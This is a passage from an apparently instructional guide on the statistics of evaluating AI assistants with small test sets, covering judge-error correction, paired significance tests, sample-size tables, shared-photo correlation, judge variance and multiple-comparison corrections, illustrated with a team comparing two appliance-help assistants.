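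Unlike prediction-powered inference, the sensitivity and specificity correction still works when the calibration and test sets have different shares of good answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and half of model A's answers are good, but the labelled answers come from an older version of A, for which only 25% were good. The judge overstates the older version's score by 20 points and the current version's by 10. Prediction-powered inference would subtract 20 points from the current version's judged rate of 60%, giving 40% instead of the true 50%.

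Prediction-powered inference therefore needs new labels for every model. Fiedler shows that adapting PPI++ to share labels between models turns it into the sensitivity and specificity correction, so it has the same risk of magnifying errors.

A judge's scores still need correcting even when it agrees closely with people. In simulations, Arawjo ran significance tests on raw judge scores for models that were equally good. With ratings from 1 to 5, the tests found false differences most often when standard agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, in the "almost perfect" range. This is probably because even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant when the judge makes little random error. For accept-or-reject marks, a higher kappa reduced the risk of false differences but didn't eliminate it.

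### Choosing the answers to label

When a new version of assistant A or B comes out, the appliance team can draw 40 questions at random, 10 from each task, with 6 on clear photos and 4 on poor ones. Three raters then each label both assistants' answers. At two minutes per answer, this takes 8 hours in total instead of 20. Labelling both assistants' answers to the same questions also lets the team check how well the judge measures the difference between the assistants.

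The raters shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, and the team shouldn't reuse answers that it used to improve the judge's prompt. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels, but that is only just enough to run the statistics and gives very wide margins of error.

The team also shouldn't label only the answers that look doubtful, because the judge probably makes more mistakes on those. It can label a larger share of the rejected answers than of the accepted ones if it adjusts for this afterwards. For example, if the judge accepts 60 of A's answers and rejects 40, people could label 16 from each group.

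| | Labelled good | Labelled bad | Each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judge (60) | 12 | 4 | 3.75 answers |
| Rejected by the judge (40) | 2 | 14 | 2.5 answers |

Without weights, the judge's sensitivity seems to be 12/14, or 0.86, and its specificity 14/18, or 0.78. With weights, the judge accepts 45 of 50 good answers, so its sensitivity is 0.9, and rejects 35 of 50 bad ones, so its specificity is 0.7. The weighted labels also give A's true rate directly: 50 good answers out of 100.

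If the team already has a stock of labelled answers from earlier comparisons, it can choose how many good and bad ones to run through the judge. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 of each to get rough error rates, then dividing the rest in this ratio:

bad answers / good answers = (1 / judged rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

For A's judged rate of 60%, the formula gives about 54 bad answers and 46 good ones out of 100, nearly an even split. For a judged rate of 90%, it gives 16 bad and 84 good. The formula is an approximation for accurate judges. The bad answers should be the assistant's own mistakes, not planted errors.

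The team should fix the number of labels in advance, because the usual confidence intervals are no longer valid if it keeps labelling until one assistant pulls ahead. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next, but a team with two assistants has little need for it.

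## How large a difference a small set can detect

Suppose people accept 60 of assistant A's 100 answers and 66 of B's, and every label is correct. B did better on these questions, but the team's claim is about all the questions users might ask. Another 100 questions of the same kind would give different totals, a variation called sampling error.

The standard error measures its typical size. For one assistant it is:

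standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

Here p is the share of accepted answers and n is the number of questions. The standard error is 4.9 points for A and 4.7 for B. If the team treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the gap is √(4.9² + 4.7²), or 6.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 13 points, so it runs from B being 7 points worse than A to B being 19 points better.

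### Comparing the assistants question by question

That calculation ignores the fact that both assistants answered the same questions. A blurred photo tends to cause trouble for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the team compares them one question at a time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each question. For accept-or-reject marks it is:

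standard error of the gap = √[(d − g²) / n]

Here d is the share of questions on which exactly one assistant gives an acceptable answer, and g is the gap. The same totals of 60 and 66 can come from very different patterns.

| Only A acceptable | Only B acceptable | 95% margin on the 6-point gap | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | ±6.1 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 18 | ±10.7 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 26 | ±13.2 | 0.46 |

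The last column comes from McNemar's exact test. The team sets aside the questions on which the assistants agree and counts how many of the rest each assistant wins. If the assistants were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of winning any of these questions. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. A result is conventionally called statistically significant if p is below 0.05. With a lead of six questions, B reaches that level only if the two assistants differ on exactly six questions and B wins them all.

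*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which one method wins 8 questions out of 20 and loses 1. The p-value is 2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹, or 0.04. Even a 35-point gap is therefore barely significant at the 0.05 level with 20 items. The test takes one line of code with SciPy's `binomtest` function, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) shows.

On OwlEval, mPLUG-Owl received an A or B on 66 of the 82 questions and MiniGPT-4 on 54, a net gain of 12. The p-value depends on how many questions earned an A or B for only one of the two models. If there were 20 such questions, the split was 16 to 4 and p is about 0.01. If there were 40, it was 26 to 14 and p is about 0.08. Given the totals, there could be as few as 12 (p = 0.0005) or as many as 44 (p of about 0.10). Ye and colleagues published only the totals, so readers can't tell which p-value is right. A team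 can avoid this problem by publishing the mark for every answer.

Pairing can roughly halve the number of questions needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between five small open models on four text benchmarks and found that an unpaired analysis typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula is paired.

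### Two questions about the same photo

The appliance team has 100 questions but only 50 photos. If B can read a dark panel and A can't, B may win both questions about it, so the second question adds less information than one about a new photo would. A version of the formula for effective judges gives the number of independent questions with the same precision:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

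Here m is the number of questions per photo and r is the correlation between results on the same photo. When two assistants are compared, r is the correlation between the differences in their marks, not between each assistant's own marks. If r is 0.3, the 100 questions give as much information as about 77 independent ones (100 / 1.3). If the assistants differ on 30 of the 100 questions, the margin rises from 10.7 points to about 12.

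The correlation between questions that share a passage varies greatly between benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for this correlation tripled the standard error for Anthropic's models. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much shared sources reduce a small test's precision by drawing many small tests from larger collections. In a collection of school mathematics problems built from templates with small changes, the correlation within a template was about 0.74. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. In a collection of programming tasks, the correlation within a software project was only about 0.04,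 but a test of 40 tasks from two projects was still only about as precise as one of 26 tasks chosen at random, because each project supplied 20 tasks.

For the appliance team, 100 photos with one question each would therefore be better than 50 photos with two, if volunteers can supply that many. Photos from the same home may also be related, since one person took them all with the same phone. But the team fixed the number of photos of each of the five kinds of appliance in advance, and Qiu shows that differences between categories add no variation from one draw to the next if every draw has the same mix.

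To allow for the shared photos, the team can subtract A's accepted answers from B's for each photo and calculate the margin from those 50 differences. This method is less reliable with few photos. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten templates.

### How many items a given gap needs

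Before writing questions, the team can estimate how many it needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

The 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the test detects a real gap of size g four times out of five. To detect a 6-point gap when the assistants differ on 30% of questions, the team needs 7.85 × (0.30 − 0.0036) / 0.0036, or about 650 questions.

| True gap | Differ on 20% of items | Differ on 30% | Differ on 40% |
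|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,740 | 2,610 | 3,480 |
| 6 points | 430 | 650 | 860 |
| 10 points | 150 | 230 | 310 |
| 15 points | 60 | 100 | 130 |
| 20 points | 30 | 50 | 70 |

*Approximate number of independent items needed for 80% power. The exact test needs somewhat more, especially in the last two rows.*

With two questions per photo and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the number of questions needed rises from 650 to about 840. A set of 100 such questions can reliably detect a gap of about 17 points.

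If B's true lead is 6 points, a test with 100 independent questions detects it only about 20% of the time. The observed lead has to be about 11 points or more to count as significant, nearly twice the true lead, so a significant result from a small set is likely to exaggerate the gap.

The share of questions on which the assistants differ is hard to know in advance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models with similar scores and found that the standard error of the gap is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For assistants that answer about 63% of questions acceptably, this implies that they differ on roughly 23% of questions. Wang's data come from tests with right or wrong answers, and marks for open-ended answers may follow a different pattern, so 30% is a sensible cautious figure. The pilot questions can provide a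 rough check.

Sample-size calculators can understate how many questions a comparison needs. Kotawala tried five tools and formulas on a comparison between scores of 65% and 60%, which needs 1,028 questions. Three of them, including the widely used G*Power, give 515 if the user applies a standard correction for paired data. These tools are designed for two separate groups, and the correction leaves out the variation in one of the two scores.

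Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example with a 3-point gap. That advice suits a public benchmark used to compare many similar models. A team that would switch assistants only for a 15-point improvement needs far fewer questions.

Gaps of a point or two are hard to confirm even on large benchmarks. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons, none of the seven gaps of 2 points or less met the standard of 80% power, while all 23 gaps above 5 points did. One of the seven was a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions.

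### Asking again and judging again

The result could change if the questions were different, if an assistant gave a different answer to the same question, or if a model judge gave a different mark to the same answer.

LLaVA-Bench provides an early measurement of the second and third sources. Liu and colleagues had LLaVA answer the 60 In-the-Wild questions three times, and its overall score had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. When GPT-4 judged one set of answers three times, the standard deviation was only 0.3. For detailed descriptions, the figures were 6.3 and 0.8. Scores varied far more when LLaVA answered again than when GPT-4 judged again, so a consistent judge does not show that the score is stable. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, and all of them used the same 60 questions, so these figures exclude the variation from choosing other questions.

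Other judges are less consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had two small GPT models score answers to 29 questions 50 times. The judge's own inconsistency accounted for 23 to 42% of the variation in scores, depending on the model. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public services, ran its judge ten times on 200 cases per task. The uncertainty in the average scores was about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

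A judge can also seem more consistent than it is. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that 99.8% of repeated judge calls initially returned identical replies, because the service that relayed the calls had stored the first reply and sent it again. A team that reruns its judge can check for this by confirming that each reply has a new identifier.

Similar totals can hide changes in individual answers. In a retest reported in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items the first time and 8 the second, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11 items. A team looking for patterns in the errors should ask each question more than once before deciding that an assistant can't answer it.

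Researchers disagree about how much repeated answers help. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. They estimate that unlimited runs would narrow the interval for a typical model's score by only 14%, and by 23% at most. About 80% of the problems were either passed or failed every time, so repeating them added little.

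On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang found that two models' scores had to differ by 11 points for a significant result, or by 8 when the models' results were paired problem by problem. Also averaging over many answers to each problem reduced the gap needed to between 2 and 4 points.

The two findings are compatible. Zhou and colleagues measured the uncertainty in a single model's score, which comes mostly from some problems being harder than others. In a paired comparison, much of that variation cancels out, so randomness in the individual answers accounts for a larger share of what remains. Zhou and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.3, which makes answers more alike, while Wang found that answer variation usually dominates at temperatures of 0.7 to 1.

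The appliance team can collect three answers to each question from each assistant and use the share that people accept as the score for that question. The sample size is still 100 questions, not 300. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all five runs as if each answer were to a separate problem, the intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems. Collecting three answers also triples the labelling, so writing more questions may be a better use of the time.

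Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute for collecting repeated answers to each question. Miller points out that a lower temperature changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions, which repeated answers can't reduce. It is better to test each assistant at the settings its app will use.

### Why more questions don't fix the choice of judge

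If a model judge does the marking, its particular tastes add an error that no number of questions can remove. Anand divides the uncertainty in a model's score, compared with other models' scores, into parts that shrink at different rates:

variance = I / n + J / k + R / (n × k)

Here n is the number of items and k is the number of judges. I reflects how much a model's relative performance varies between items, J reflects how much judges differ in how they score that model, and R reflects everything else. With one judge, adding items does not change the J term.

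Anand estimated these parts from 350,000 scores that nine judges gave to text answers. With one judge, even with unlimited items, two models had to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for the difference to be significant. The median improvement in a sample of published results was 0.28 points. The panel included a deliberately weak judge, and disagreement was lower among the six current models. Disagreement was also far lower when judges chose the better of two answers, but the order of the answers then biased their choices.

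Ignoring the error that comes from relying on one judge and one prompt does more harm as a set grows. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value less often as the number of items increased, because the intervals narrowed around a result that still depended on that judge and prompt. Human labels for some of the answers can correct much of this error.

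### Error bars that work for small sets

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and the standard error with every score. A report comparing two models should also give the gap between their scores, the standard error and confidence interval of that gap, and the correlation between the two models' marks. If questions share images or passages, the report should also give the number of images or passages.

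Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation fails for sets with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time on average. That average includes models with true scores near 0% or 100%, where the method is least accurate. The shortfall is much smaller for scores around 60%.

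It matters more for the team's individual tasks. In the earlier example, people accepted 22 of A's 25 answers about reading text. The usual formula gives an interval from 75% to 101%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. If they had accepted all 25, the formula would give an interval with no width, as though A could never make a mistake.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval always stays between 0% and 100%. For 22 out of 25 it runs from 70% to 96%, and for 25 out of 25 from 87% to 100%. A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which scores are plausible and updates it with the results. If all scores are assumed equally plausible at the start, the interval for 22 out of 25 is almost the same as Wilson's. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is also safe but usually wider than necessary.

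For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method that models both assistants' marks together and can also give the probability that one assistant is better. A simpler version uses only the questions on which the assistants differ. If B wins 18 of these and A wins 12, and we assume beforehand that every possible split is equally plausible, the probability that B is better is about 86%. This may be more useful for a decision than a p-value of 0.36. If the assistants cost the same and the team has to choose one now, B is the better choice. But 86% is too low to support a public claim that B is better, and it depends on the assumption about splits.

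### Many models and repeated use

A team that makes many comparisons will find some significant differences by chance. Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about two false findings on average.

The simplest correction for multiple tests, Bonferroni, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. By Kotawala's figures, correcting for 45 pairs roughly doubles the number of items needed, so detecting a 6-point difference would take about 1,400 items instead of 650.

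Comparing two assistants on four tasks also means running four tests, which lowers the limit for p from 0.05 to 0.0125. A led on reading text by 22 to 18. Even if A won every question on which the two differed, the split would be 4 to 0 and p would be 0.125, far above that limit. The team should therefore decide in advance which comparison is the main one. The study that retested Opus 5 specified 28 tests in writing before the main set was run and labelled the others exploratory.

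Tuning causes a similar problem. Suppose the team tries ten prompts for assistant A, all with a true rate of 60%, and keeps the one that scores highest on the 100 questions. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the winner will score between 67% and 68% on average. The score will be inflated less if the prompts fail on the same questions, but it will still tend to be too high. This would be unfair to B, which has only one prompt.

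The same thing happens if a team tries several judges or judging prompts and keeps the one whose result it likes. Messing estimates that averaging over these choices, instead of picking one, reduces the scope for such manipulation by about 43%.

The appliance team can tune prompts on the pilot questions, giving both assistants the same number of attempts, and run the 100 questions once at the end. If it has already tuned on the 100, it needs new questions for the final comparison. It should also report how many prompt versions it tried.

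### Large gaps, rare faults and reading the answers

A small set is enough to detect a large difference. On OwlEval's 35 reasoning questions, the full mPLUG-Owl succeeded on about 28 and the version without instruction training on about 6. In the least favourable case, where no question was solved by both, the split would be 28 to 6 and p about 0.0002. Allowing for shared images would weaken the evidence somewhat but would not change the conclusion. Developers testing whether a major change to a model worked often see gaps of this size.

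Small sets can also reveal faults. If an assistant gives unsafe advice in 5% of its answers, 100 independent questions have a 99% chance of producing at least one unsafe answer. If the rate is 1%, the chance is 63%. One unsafe answer proves that the fault exists, but finding none doesn't prove that the assistant is safe, because an assistant with a true rate of 3% would still give no unsafe answers to 100 questions about 5% of the time.

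People can also read every answer in a small set and learn more than they would from the marks alone. Liu and colleagues suggest, based on LLaVA's mistake about the strawberry yogurt, that the model sometimes treats an image as a collection of unconnected patches. They could not have inferred this from an average score, though one answer isn't enough to confirm it. To test it, they would need more photos in which two familiar things appear close together but don't belong together.

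Wang argues that using very hard problems doesn't make up for a small sample, because automatic marking records only pass or fail, even when a problem takes a great deal of work. Interviewers learn more from a few hard problems because they watch how the candidate solves them.

The appliance team can start by reading both answers to each of the 30 questions on which A and B differ, which takes two hours at two minutes per answer. If A gave the right programme but left out a step in most of B's 18 wins, a better prompt may fix the problem, and the team can write new questions to check.
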